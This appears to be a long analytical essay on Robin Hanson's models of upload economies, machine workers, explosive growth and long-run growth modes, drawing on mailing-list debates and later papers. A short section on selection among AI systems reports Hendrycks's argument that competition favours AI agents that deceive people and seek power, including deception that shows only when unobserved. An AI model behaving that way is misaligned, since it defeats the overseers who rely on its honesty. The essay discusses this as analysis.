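At the maximum, $G$ equals 1. Each colony turns everything it can into seeds, and on average only one founds another colony, even if the colony launches a trillion. If the danger is constant along the route, seeds twice as hard to destroy would survive one time in a million instead of one time in a trillion, so colonists would put up to a million times as many resources into each. Any resources a colony used to live well would leave fewer for seeds.

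Most settled space would eventually lie far behind this frontier, but colonists who fell behind would inherit the frontier's values. Hanson expected them to hurry after the others rather than build lasting civilisations. He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He wanted the model to explain why nearby stars show no sign of use even if colonists once passed through. He suggested that collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile for them.

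The result holds only if the frontier stays open for many generations. Wei Dai, a member of the Extropians list, asked in March 1998 whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions and not in their interiors. Hanson doubted that the interiors would escape it for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to see. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make relatively short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If ships settled distant galaxies directly, there would be few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies.

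Hanson himself lists further gaps, including agreements between colonies, property rights, and later waves of slower colonists with other preferences. In *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) reported that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper. As a forecast, it is much more speculative than the upload essay, because it assumes that technology has stopped changing and that nobody controls the frontier. It is useful here because it shows how complete the loss could be if competition never let up.

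### Bostrom on beings nobody would miss

In Hanson's essay, people whose values do not pay become a small, wealthy minority. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how evolution might instead eliminate such people, along with everything that gives life its worth, while the economy kept growing and becoming more complex.

In one of his scenarios, uploads hand more and more of their thinking to specialised software because it does each task better, until they are efficient arrangements of modules without consciousness. In the other, the workers still have experiences but have lost play, humour, art and friendship. These may have helped humans survive and reproduce, for instance as displays of ability that were hard to fake. They could disappear if employers found a cheaper way to check what a worker can do.

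Bostrom did not claim that either scenario was likely. The outsourcing scenario depends on whether a mind without experience could do all the same work, which is unsettled. He argued more generally that if the fittest beings are not the ones whose lives are worth living, any one group that restrains itself will only be outcompeted. He thought the only remedy would then be a globally coordinated policy that favored beings whose lives are worth living, for example by taxing the others. This might take a world government or some other singleton.

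### Patient people with other purposes

In the example of the two lineages, the spenders lost because of when they spent their money. Suppose a third lineage wants to fill the world with music, but reinvests all its income for the first century. At the end of that century, it will be just as rich as the lineage that wants only more copies. Selection acts on what people do, and people with very different aims may do the same things for a long time.

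Groups could compete as hard as anyone for now and begin to live by their values once rivals can no longer threaten them. According to Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Carl Shulman made an argument of this kind in 2012 and Paul Christiano elaborated it a year later. Keeping a purpose in the meantime costs very little. If the music lovers spent a millionth of their income on keeping a record of their purpose and checking each copy against it, they would still hold 49.999% of the joint wealth after a century of 45% annual growth.

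This reply fits well with the results Hanson cited. The survivors in Hansson and Stuart's model give distant generations full weight, and those in Blume and Easley's are as patient as possible. Neither result requires people to want wealth for its own sake. A lineage with a plan for the year 3000 already has the required patience, while one that merely enjoys making copies may not.

But patience is worthwhile only if the competition ends. If rivals can always overtake someone who stops to enjoy their wealth, there is never a good time to stop. Assadi mentions one way the competition might end. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other, so whoever holds one will be out of reach of rivals elsewhere. He adds that people might not be willing to give up so much for benefits so far away.

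The reply also applies only to values that can wait, such as wanting the world to contain great music one day, and not to wanting time with a spouse this year. Waiting does not help the copies who work in the meantime, whose lives are as poor under a patient music lover as under anyone else. Most of what people now care about happens during their own lives, so the values that survived could be unfamiliar, even if admirable.

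### Exact copying as a safeguard

Exact inheritance makes selection efficient, but it can also stop values from changing, because perfect copies provide none of the new variation that evolution needs. Assadi makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people. Such systems need not age or die, error-correcting codes can protect what they store, and someone can restore an earlier version if their goals drift.

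Uploads might end up in a similar position for an economic reason. Hanson warned that uploads might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. If so, investors would train backups made before that age. A lineage that keeps restarting from the same backup also keeps returning to its values, which would slow the later, more gradual part of the evolution he describes.

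A lineage that copies itself faithfully keeps its values from drifting, but it can still lose to competitors. The spenders in the example could keep their values intact for a century and still end up with about 1% of the wealth. Exact copying is enough only if the lineage is already winning or its society has ended the competition. Assadi has the second case in mind, since he imagines AGIs with stable goals making the important decisions and enforcing the law.

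### Stopping the race

Hanson accepted that coordination could change the outcome. In an essay on space colonists, Hanson (2008) wrote that the personalities that prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. But in an earlier reply to Bradbury on the mailing list, Hanson (2003) said that only unified control over the universe would allow anyone to take over evolution in the long run.

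Assadi gives two alternatives to a world government: strong agreements among many parties, and weapons and distances that favour defence so heavily that a group can ignore its rivals. If none of the three stops competition from producing a world almost nobody would have chosen, he calls the result an "evolutionary future". His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, and they gradually displaced the hunter-gatherers. Nobody could have prevented this, because no one could coordinate on that scale. Some islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them.

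If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three safeguards, its probability is at least

$$P(\text{no government}) \times P(\text{no agreements}) \times P(\text{no defensive advantage}),$$

where each term assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance has to accept at least one chance in eight, before allowing for the possibility that humanity dies out first. To get below 1% with equal odds for each, they would have to be nearly 80% confident in every one. The formula does not show that the danger is large, because the inputs are guesses and its starting assumption may be false. Patient groups, for instance, might keep their values intact until the competition ended by itself. It does show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger.

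Many institutions survive today even though they seem to put countries at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi's example is strict regulation of nuclear power, which he thinks leaves countries with dirtier and more costly energy. He doubts that this will last. For now, incomes are far above subsistence, and technology changes so quickly that selection has little time to eliminate such institutions. If growth and invention eventually slowed, they could become much harder to sustain.

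### Selection among AI systems

This reasoning can also apply to minds that are not copies of people. Assadi describes digital minds that evolve to be better at their jobs, which might mean greater focus, more joy in the work, or more fear of doing it badly. Joy and fear could be equally good for output, so we could infer very little from such a mind's productivity about whether its life is worth living.

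Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to present-day AI in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). He argued that competition among companies and among militaries would lead them to hand over more and more work to AI agents, and that the agents most likely to spread would be those that deceive people and gain power. He suggested designing agents' motives carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

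Hanson's mechanism applies only partly to AI systems. His uploads earn wages, borrow, and buy their own copies, so a lineage's values determine how fast it grows. If a company owns an AI system, the company keeps the income and decides which version to copy. That is closer to breeding animals than to evolution in the wild, and breeders can select for traits, such as docility, that would be useless or harmful in the wild. In Hanson's account lenders also favour pliable uploads, so early selection among AI systems might well produce obedient ones. Hendrycks worries that rivalry between the owners would make them careless about what else they were selecting for, and a breeder can easily miss a trait, such as skill at deception, that appears only when nobody is checking. AI systems would be much more like Hanson's uploads if they could own property and pay for their own hardware.

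## A growth model in which machines can replace workers

The arguments about copying and selection predict where wages would settle, but they don't give a growth rate or explain why wages have mostly risen during two centuries of labour-saving machines. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson tried to account for both past rises in wages and a later fall with one set of equations. He changed the standard textbook model of growth, the Solow–Swan model, as little as he could.

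### The production function

World product depends on technology, labour and two kinds of capital:

$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U.$$

Here $Y$ is world product per year and $A$ is the general level of technology. Labour, $L$, is the sum of the work people do, $H$, and the work machines do in their place, $U$. $M$ is ordinary computers, which help workers but cannot replace them. $K$ is everything else, including factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so if $\beta = 0.5$, then 1% more capital raises output by about 0.5%.

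The model multiplies labour by the other inputs, including computers ($M$), so computers complement labour: an extra one makes every worker more valuable. It adds human workers ($H$) and machine workers ($U$) together, so an extra machine worker has the same effect as an extra person and lowers the marginal product of everyone else who works. Machines can therefore be both complements to and substitutes for human workers in the same economy.

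Hanson set $\alpha$ at 0.25, $\beta$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.02. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. He assumed such diminishing returns to keep growth steady, but noted that growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns.

The world consumes part of its output, $C$, and invests the rest:

$$Y = C + K' + P\,(M' + U').$$

A prime marks the yearly increase in a quantity. $P$ is the cost of a unit of computer capital, which can serve as either an ordinary computer or a machine worker. Computer prices had long fallen much faster than other prices. Hanson let $P$ halve every two years, so its rate of decline, $\pi$, is 0.347 a year.

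### When machine workers become worth building

Someone who buys a computer gives up the interest on the money and also loses out as new computers get cheaper. If the interest rate is $I$, the computer has to earn

$$(I + \pi)P$$

a year. At 6% interest, for example, a $100,000 machine would need to earn about $41,000 in its first year.

As long as human wages are lower than this, nobody builds machine workers, and $U$ is zero. The wage $w$ is then the marginal product of human labour,

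$$w = \frac{\alpha Y}{H},$$

which rises in step with output per head. Meanwhile $P$ keeps falling. Investors start to build machine workers when the two meet, at

$$\frac{\alpha Y}{H} = (I + \pi)P.$$

With a wage of $50,000 and 6% interest, a machine worker becomes worth building when it costs about $123,000. If computer prices were constant, investors would pay up to $833,000 for the same machine, but falling prices make it worthwhile to wait. A machine worker that cost $10 million would become worth building about twelve years later, even without a breakthrough at that point, because wages would have kept rising and computer prices would have kept falling.

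From then on, investors hold wages at $(I + \pi)P$ by building more machine workers whenever wages rise above it, as with the copies of the contract lawyer. Since interest rates are constant in steady growth, wages fall at the same rate as computer prices. A $50,000 wage would fall to about $1,600 after ten years. Hanson pointed out that wages might fall below what a human needs to live on if machines can subsist on less, though people who own a share of the machines might still get richer.

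### Growth before and after

The growth rate of output, $g$, is the growth of technology plus the growth of each input, weighted by its exponent:

$$g = g_A + \alpha g_L + \beta g_K + \gamma g_M.$$

Investors build ordinary capital until its return equals the constant interest rate. This keeps $K$ in proportion to output, so $g_K = g$. They also keep the total value of computers in proportion to output. Because the price of a computer falls at rate $\pi$, the number of computers grows at $g + \pi$.

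Without machine workers, labour grows only as fast as the human population, at a rate $n$. Solving for $g$ gives

$$g = \frac{g_A + \alpha n + \gamma\pi}{1 - \beta - \gamma} = \frac{0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.015 + 0.02 \times 0.347}{0.48} \approx 0.043.$$

This uses Hanson's growth rates of 1% for technology and 1.5% for population. The result is the familiar 4.3% a year. With machine workers, labour becomes something that investors can buy more of, so it grows at $g + \pi$ like any other use of computers:

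$$g = \frac{g_A + (\alpha + \gamma)\pi}{1 - \alpha - \beta - \gamma} = \frac{0.01 + 0.27 \times 0.347}{0.23} \approx 0.45.$$

The numerator is five times larger than before, because falling computer prices now affect inputs with a combined exponent of 0.27 instead of 0.02. The denominator has roughly halved, because slow human population growth no longer holds back economic growth. Together these changes make growth about ten times faster.

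In the same equations, the number of machine workers grows at $g + \pi$, which is 0.45 + 0.347, or about 80% a year, and so doubles every ten and a half months. After ten years, there would be about 2,900 times as many of them, while world product would be only 90 times larger. Output per worker, counting machines as workers, would therefore fall to about 1/32 of its starting value, which quantifies the Malthusian result from the upload essay.

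The 45% is a steady rate that the economy approaches over time. If machines already supplied nearly all labour but factories and roads were still growing at their old 4.3%, output would grow at about 17% a year. If the share of output invested in such capital never changed, growth would reach about 24% after ten years and 34% after twenty. People might invest more, though. With the preferences Hanson gives as an example, and if people discount the future by 2% a year, interest rates would rise from about 6% to 47%, and the share of output invested, including spending on education, from 36% to 74%. He did not work out the saving his growth rate implies, and that saving seems to me one of the less comfortable consequences of the model.

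### Why wages could rise for two centuries first

In the simplest version, machines become able to do every human job at the same moment. Hanson's second version spreads this out. It has a continuum of jobs, each of which complements all the others, arranged in order of how much better people are at them than machines. Let $b$ be the fraction of jobs that machines do. Machines hold the jobs below this border, people hold those above it, and the two are equally cost-effective at the border itself. The wage is then

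$$w = \rho(1 - b)\frac{Y}{H},$$

where $\rho$ is the combined exponent of all the jobs. Wages therefore depend on output per head and on the fraction of jobs that people still do.

Automation can raise wages for a very long time and then lower them. When machines take over the first tenth of jobs, wages fall 10% relative to output per head, and four years of growth at Hanson's pre-machine rate more than make up for the loss. But when machines go from 90% of jobs to 99%, the fraction left to people falls from a tenth to a hundredth, and output per head would have to rise tenfold to keep wages level.

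The wage also has to equal the yearly cost of a machine multiplied by the human advantage in the border job, $a(b)$:

$$w = a(b)\,(I + \pi)P.$$

If computer prices halve every two years, wages hold steady only if people's advantage over machines in jobs at the border between human and machine work doubles in that time. This can happen while machines are moving into jobs that are much harder for them than the last ones. If there is a limit to the human advantage, wages must eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If there is no limit and the advantage rises steeply enough, the model allows wages to keep rising.

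In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson later explained this by comparing tasks to a landscape partly under water. Machines do the tasks under water, people do those on dry land, and the water rises as machines improve. Mass production mechanized car assembly in the 1920s, which raised the wages of designers and machinists but cut the pay of saddle makers and stable hands. Wages would fall sharply if the water reached a wide plateau, where a small further rise would let machines take over a huge number of jobs. Hanson expected such a plateau if the cheapest intelligent machines were uploads, since an upload should be about as good as a person at most tasks.

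Hanson also worked out how quickly the border might move. In one example, people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the scale as in the job one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per head grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing 25% of jobs to doing 75% in about four years. His equations imply that output per head would more than double over those years, while wages would fall by about 22%. If the ratio were a hundred instead of three, the change would take about ten years. The speed of the transition therefore depends a good deal on this ratio, which nobody had measured.

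His growth equation for this version contains a term that slows growth when the human advantage at the border rises quickly. That term appears to be a mistake. Differentiating his production function does not produce it, because moving a job across the border makes no immediate difference when people and machines do it equally well. Removing the term speeds up growth somewhat during the transition and does not affect the wage results.

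### Jobs kept for people

Some customers might pay extra to be served by a real human, as a mark of status. Hanson allowed for this by reserving 0.05 of labour's original exponent of 0.25 for jobs that only people can do. World product then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

Wages change much more than growth does, now rising with output per head by about 30% a year instead of halving every two years. If labour's share suddenly fell to a fifth of its old level, with output unchanged, wages would drop by four fifths and then take five to six years to recover. Whether wages eventually rise or fall depends on whether some demand for human service survives, which can't be determined from the model.

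Hanson also let people in the model choose how many hours they work. They value consumption and leisure but also get some fulfilment from work, so they work less once wages are negligible but do not stop.

### Learning by doing

In the model so far, technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does, which economists call exogenous growth. In an endogenous model, the economy's own activity drives the improvement. Doug Bailey, a member of the Extropians list, suggested on 4 October 1998 that an endogenous model might suit advanced AI better, and that there might be a strong case for dropping diminishing returns.

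Hanson replied the next day that endogenous models can produce a wider range of growth rates and that economists agree less about how to build them. He had chosen exogenous growth "to avoid the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup implications". He agreed that the simplest endogenous model would be interesting to try. He thought this was the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital, so returns to capital never diminish. Two days later, he told another member, J. Maxwell Legg, that he wanted something closer to a lower bound on growth than to the most realistic model.

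The finished paper does include an endogenous example, though not the AK model, and Hanson thanks Bailey in it for helpful discussions. In the example, general technology improves with all the output the world has ever produced, raised to a power $\varphi$. Computer prices fall with all past computer use, raised to a power $\psi$. Steady growth is then

$$g = \frac{\tilde\alpha n}{1 - \beta - \varphi - \tilde\gamma/(1 - \psi)},$$

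where $\tilde\alpha$ is the exponent that human labour keeps and $\tilde\gamma$ is the exponent of all computers, including machine workers. Values of 0.23 for $\varphi$ and 0.89 for $\psi$ reproduce the old 16-year doubling time.

A small shift from people to machines now speeds up growth greatly, because cheaper computers lead to more computer use, which makes computers cheaper still. If $\tilde\alpha$ falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time in Hanson's model drops from 16 years to 13 months. (The rounded values he prints give nearly 15 months, but unrounded ones give 13.) With exogenous growth, the same shift would reduce the doubling time only to 14 years. At 0.24 the denominator becomes negative, so no steady growth rate exists and growth keeps accelerating.

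This result is too sensitive to its assumptions to serve as a forecast. The equation treats machine workers and ordinary computers alike, so growth would also explode if ordinary computers took over one percentage point of labour's exponent, even without machine intelligence. Hanson's value for $\psi$ also rests on the assumption that accumulated use caused the whole fall in computer prices, with each doubling of use cutting the price by 46%. If some of the fall had other causes, the economy could automate more before steady growth broke down. The example does support his reply to Bailey, since a small change in an endogenous model's parameters can produce almost any speedup.

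### How much depends on the assumptions

The table below shows how growth responds to other changes. The doubling times in the first four rows are Hanson's, and those in the remaining rows come from applying his exogenous growth equation to different assumptions.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers | 45% | 18 months |
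| Machine workers, all exponents 20% higher | about 150% | under 6 months |
| Machine workers, some jobs kept for people | 31% | 27 months |
| Computer prices halve every 2.5 years | 37% | 23 months |
| Computer prices halve every 4 years | 25% | 34 months |
| Half of machine labour's exponent belongs to software that never gets cheaper | 26% | 32 months |
| Computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |

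The last row matters most because it shows that growth would return to about 4.3%, the rate before machine workers existed, if computer prices stopped falling once machines had taken over. A tenfold speedup in this model requires machines to replace people and to keep getting cheaper at the same pace, even as the number bought each year more than doubles. Hanson sets the price from outside the model, so this demand never pushes it up.

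Machines have improved faster than workers, but by less than Hanson's computer prices suggest. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that within individual tasks in key American sectors, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Their estimate covers more than computers. Even if machine workers got cheaper by only 3% a year, Hanson's equation would give growth of about 8%.

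The software row covers Hanson's third version, in which people need training, computers need software, and only hardware gets cheaper quickly. He called his results robust to this change. Their direction does stay the same, but growth is considerably slower if software makes up much of the cost of a machine worker. The cost of robot bodies raises the same problem for physical jobs.

Hanson assumes that capital never wears out and is ready as soon as someone pays for it. These assumptions seem unrealistic but have fairly little effect on the results. If machines lost a fifth of their capacity every year, they would have to earn more to be worth building, which would delay the first machine workers by about a year. But their required earnings would still fall at the same rate as $P$, so steady growth would be unchanged. A constant delay in construction would also leave steady growth unchanged,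 although it would lengthen the transition.

Depreciation matters more when the saving rate is fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tested a similar exogenous model with constant returns and no technological progress. They found that growth could exceed 30% a year even at constant hardware prices, if a machine worker cost about $15,000 and the economy saved a fifth of its output. With depreciation of around 30% a year, it would have to save two fifths. Investment delays of a few years reduced growth only slightly. The $15,000 figure depends on a guess about how much computation a brain performs, and if the true amount were ten times higher, they thought such growth unlikely at current prices. In Hanson's model, prices have to fall to overcome diminishing returns, whereas an economy with constant returns can grow quickly just by building more machines.

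Hanson also left out new kinds of jobs. If people invented new work faster than machines learned to do it, $b$ could stay low. New jobs would do less to keep $b$ low if the machines were uploads, which could learn a new job about as well as the people they were copied from.

His description of the model as something like a lower bound is therefore only partly right. Exogenous technology and diminishing returns hold growth down. But he also assumed that computer prices would keep falling without slowing and that investors could buy any number of machines at those prices, which both raise growth.

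### Other objections from the mailing list

Bailey also thought machine managers would use capital far more efficiently than people with business degrees, for example by adjusting a company's investments as new data arrived. Hanson answered that a fall in the price of computation already captured this. His answer covers cheaper management but not management that speeds up technological progress in general. Each extra percentage point of technology growth would add more than four points to growth after the transition.

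Joe Jenkins asked why the paper assumed that sentient machines would be slaves. Hanson replied that it did not, and that slavery would not change the results because investors could recover their costs either as owners or as lenders. Jenkins also doubted that machine labour could grow to meet any demand, since minds might object to seeing thousands of copies of themselves, and suicide rates might soar. Hanson accepted that governments might intervene, but wanted to work out first what would happen if they did not.

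Mike Lorrey read the paper as a forecast of poverty for everyone. Hanson denied this, saying his results were consistent both with humans getting all the consumption and with humans getting no more per head than the machines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, raised a more serious danger. He cited Mark Gubrud's argument, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, that fully automated arms production would tempt roughly equal powers to build up their forces and strike first. Yudkowsky wrote that growth as fast as in Hanson's model would shatter national economies and probably end in the violent death of a significant fraction of humanity.

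Hanson doubted that faster technological change makes wars worse, since technology was changing much faster than a thousand years earlier and wars were not clearly worse. He added that even if Gubrud was right, a forecast of war did not contradict a forecast of growth, wages and population. That is logically correct, but a war on the scale Yudkowsky feared would destroy factories and interrupt the trade in computer parts, and Hanson's growth rate depends on neither happening.

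## World history as a sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson argues that the world economy has grown at a nearly constant rate for very long stretches and has jumped to a far higher rate only two or three times. He then works out what another such jump would look like. His growth model gave a tenfold speedup only if computers kept getting cheaper, but this paper does not need that assumption.

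### The data

Nobody kept accounts of world product until the last century or two. In 1998, the economic historian Brad De Long estimated earlier world product from population. Most past economies were Malthusian, so he could use population estimates as a proxy for output. He also assumed that income per head was somewhat higher when population was growing faster.

In the May 2000 version, Hanson kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onwards but dropped the three older ones, which were based on a single 1960 article. He replaced them with population estimates of about 10,000 around two million BC, a number researchers had inferred from genetic evidence, and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points. He measured world product by the number of people it could support at subsistence level.

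### Two fits to the same history

Hanson pictures the economy as an old sector with a new one growing inside it. Each sector grows at its own constant rate, and the new one is too small to notice until it has nearly caught up. The simplest formula for this is a sum of exponentials, one for each growth mode. With four exponentials, the curve differs from the data by an average of 1.8%.

For comparison, he fitted a hyperbola, a curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger until output becomes infinite on a particular date. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and differed from the data by 10%. The comparison somewhat favored the exponentials, because four of them have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three.

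One of the four modes, with a doubling time of 58 years, was hard to interpret. Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum cannot produce a slow enough transition from farming to industry. He therefore tried three modes joined by a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function:

$$C(x, y) = \left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}.$$

Here $x$ is the old mode, $y$ is the new one, and $a$ determines how abruptly one gives way to the other. If $a$ is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. If $a$ is very large, output simply equals whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is instant. In between, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weight on the new mode is

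$$\frac{y^a}{x^a + y^a}.$$

The smaller $a$ is, the more slowly this weight shifts as the new mode grows. Hanson interprets values above 1 as substitution and values below 1 as complementarity. His estimate of $a$ for the arrival of farming was 2.4, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial techniques improved farming. With these estimates, the weight on farming rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, a hundredth of the hunting economy's doubling time. The same shift to industry took about 430 years, nearly half the farming economy's doubling time.

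| Mode | Doubling time, four modes added | Largest from | Doubling time, three modes joined by CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | | |
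| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The first row is not part of either fit. Hanson added it because a human economy could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain, and the largest animal brains had been doubling in size at a roughly steady rate since the Cambrian period.

The CES version fits the data only very slightly better than the plain sum. It misses the data by 1.7% on average, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller, with the same number of adjustable parameters. Yet the two fits give very different descriptions of the present. In the CES version, which Hanson prefers, industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years and does not overtake the older mode until 2020.

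Hal Finney questioned both figures in March 2000, replying to Hanson on the mailing list about an earlier draft. He doubted that world farming was still larger than industry, and thought a doubling time of 15 to 20 years, roughly the record of the Dow Jones share index, was more believable. In the May version, Hanson grants that the "old" mode must include much of the economy outside farming. He explains the gap between 6.3 years and the actual 15 or so by saying that we are in the middle of a long transition. If so, growth should keep rising towards about 12% a year over the next two centuries, even if no new mode appears.

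Hanson tentatively explained the industrial mode by the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, long before the economy as a whole grew that fast, and the number of American engineers had doubled every ten years. He considered this only weak evidence.

### Drawing the next mode from the past ones

Hanson treats each past jump as a random draw from a fixed distribution. The next jump should then resemble one of the earlier ones, so he divides the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each past speedup.

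| Past jump | Speedup | Next doubling time if it is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | about 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | about 145 times | 2.3 weeks |

He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The simple calculation is much less precise. Four past jumps, some of them small, give estimates of the next doubling time of roughly two and a half weeks, five weeks, one year and four years.

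The dates for the next mode depend on how one measures the length of a mode. Hanson first counts how many times world product doubled because of each mode. Hunting accounts for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6, but industry has already produced more than 9.2, so by this measure the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Only the 16 doublings of brain size give a future date, 2072. He then counts only the doublings that happen while a mode is the largest. Industry has barely begun by that measure, and the dates become 2067, 2075 and 2120. The plain sum gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

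To show what a transition might be like, Hanson assumed a new growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks that first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Hanson admitted that it was hard to see in much detail how an economy could grow so fast, but he pointed out that computer hardware already doubled every one to two years. He also noted that some writers expected computers to replace most human labour once a desktop machine matched a brain, which they predicted would happen in the mid-2020s.

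Hanson also tested the method using only the figures up to 1900. The plain sum forecasts that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, compared with the actual 37-fold increase in his data. The CES version forecasts only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it puts industry's takeover at about 2060 instead of 2020. It still gives nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, and he concluded that the method estimates speeds more reliably than dates.

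That is a fair test of whether the curve can extrapolate a transition already under way. But by 1900 the industrial revolution was more than a century old, while the next mode, if there is one, may not yet show up in the data. A closer parallel would be a forecaster in 1500 who knew Hanson's figures for brains, hunting and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speedups would have given a next doubling time of about four or six years, which is fairly close to the actual figure. But if the forecaster had assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting did, they would have put the change at around AD 3200.

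### How the forecast changed

Hanson's forecasts from this method changed several times in two and a half years.

| Version | Next doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998, first announcement | one month to four years | within about 50 years |
| September 1998, as he cites it in the growth model | one to two years | median around 2025 |
| March 2000 | weeks | within a century |
| May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the preferred fit | within a century |
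| December 2000 | days | within a century |

The June 1998 range, which Hanson gave alongside a current doubling time of 15 years, is close to what the plain sum still produced in May 2000. Much of the shift from years to weeks therefore seems to come from his preference for the CES fit, which rested on that 8.5% improvement in squared error. The later change from weeks to days may be smaller than it looks, because Hanson describes each mode in the December abstract as about a hundred times faster than the last, and 6.3 years divided by a hundred is 23 days, or just over three weeks.

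As the forecast speed rose, Hanson's abstracts became more cautious. Hanson (2000) announced the March revision in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, writing that we "should expect" the transition within a century. In April he called it likely, and in May he wrote that we may see one. By December he wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" that one might appear, which is the wording that fits the evidence best.

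### A slower route through saving

Hanson's investment essay, also from June 1998, explains fast growth quite differently, as the outcome of a market for capital. People supply capital by saving, and they demand a higher return if they expect to be much richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. Technology determines how many projects are worth investing in.

Let $g$ be the growth of consumption per head, $n$ the growth of population, $s$ the fraction of capital used to make more capital, and $A$ the total return on it. Investors keep a fraction $i$ of that return, and the rest goes to other people, for example when they copy an invention. If people discount the future at rate $p$ and have risk aversion $a$ (not the $a$ of the CES formula), then

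$$iA = p + ag, \qquad g + n = sA.$$

Combining the two gives the growth of the whole economy:

$$g + n = \frac{s\,(p - an)}{i - as}.$$

Hanson sets $a$ at 1, $p$ at 3% and $n$ at 1.4%, so growth depends only on the ratio $s/i$. He estimated that ratio at 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. At 68%, the economy grows by 3.4% a year. It would grow by about 14% a year at 90% and about 30% at 95%, and growth would increase without limit as the ratio approached 100%. The ratio had been rising by about a fifth of a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would reach 100% in about 2150.

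This account does not require a jump in growth. Hanson argued that a single invention was unlikely to cause one, because growth depends on the return from the worst project that anyone still finances. A brilliant invention improves the best projects, but rivals race to be first and start so early that they use up most of the extra profit. Other inputs also become bottlenecks. He wrote that even if electricity cost almost nothing to generate, the economy would gain little at first, because consumers pay mostly for transporting it.

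Hanson's condition was that an invention improve almost every form of capital at once. A machine that could do any human job would come much closer to meeting it than cheap electricity would, since nearly every project needs labour. Nick Bostrom suggested in his published comment on the essay that superintelligence and nanotechnology together would be broad enough. Hanson agreed that both might have very wide uses, but doubted that early breakthroughs in either would lead quickly to more advanced ones.

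Bostrom also objected that the forecast for 2150 rested on three data points with no margin of error, leaving out the figure for 1750, which Hanson called very crude. He added that people might have saved more simply because plague, upheaval and greedy monarchs had become less likely to prevent them from enjoying the proceeds. Hanson did not dispute that his extrapolation was "especially problematic", but replied that he was now working on a sum of exponentials with De Long's much longer series.

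### Two or three jumps and very old data

The longer series has more data points, but a forecast of the next jump depends on the number of past jumps, and there are still only three, or two without animal brains. If every jump is an independent draw from the same distribution, as Hanson assumes, the chance that a fourth falls between the smallest and largest of the first three is one half. The next doubling time would then be as likely to fall outside the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks as inside it. With two past jumps, the chance that the next falls between them is one third.

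The close agreement among the three speedups also appeared only after Hanson changed the oldest data. In the draft that Finney quoted, the CES fit had an extra early mode that doubled every 1.4 million years, followed by a hunting mode that doubled every 130,000 years. The second mode was about ten times faster than the first, and a similar speedup from the industrial mode would give a doubling time of about seven months. When he replaced the prehistoric population figures in April, the early mode disappeared and growth in brain size took its place.

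The replacement figures also have problems. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that the genetic estimate of 10,000 people counts only the breeding population from which people today descend, and other groups may have been alive at the time. He also found what looks like an arithmetical error behind the figure of half a million people at 750,000 BC. The source multiplies 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, but the product is about 9.7 million. Roodman wrote to its author, who readily agreed that there was probably a mistake.

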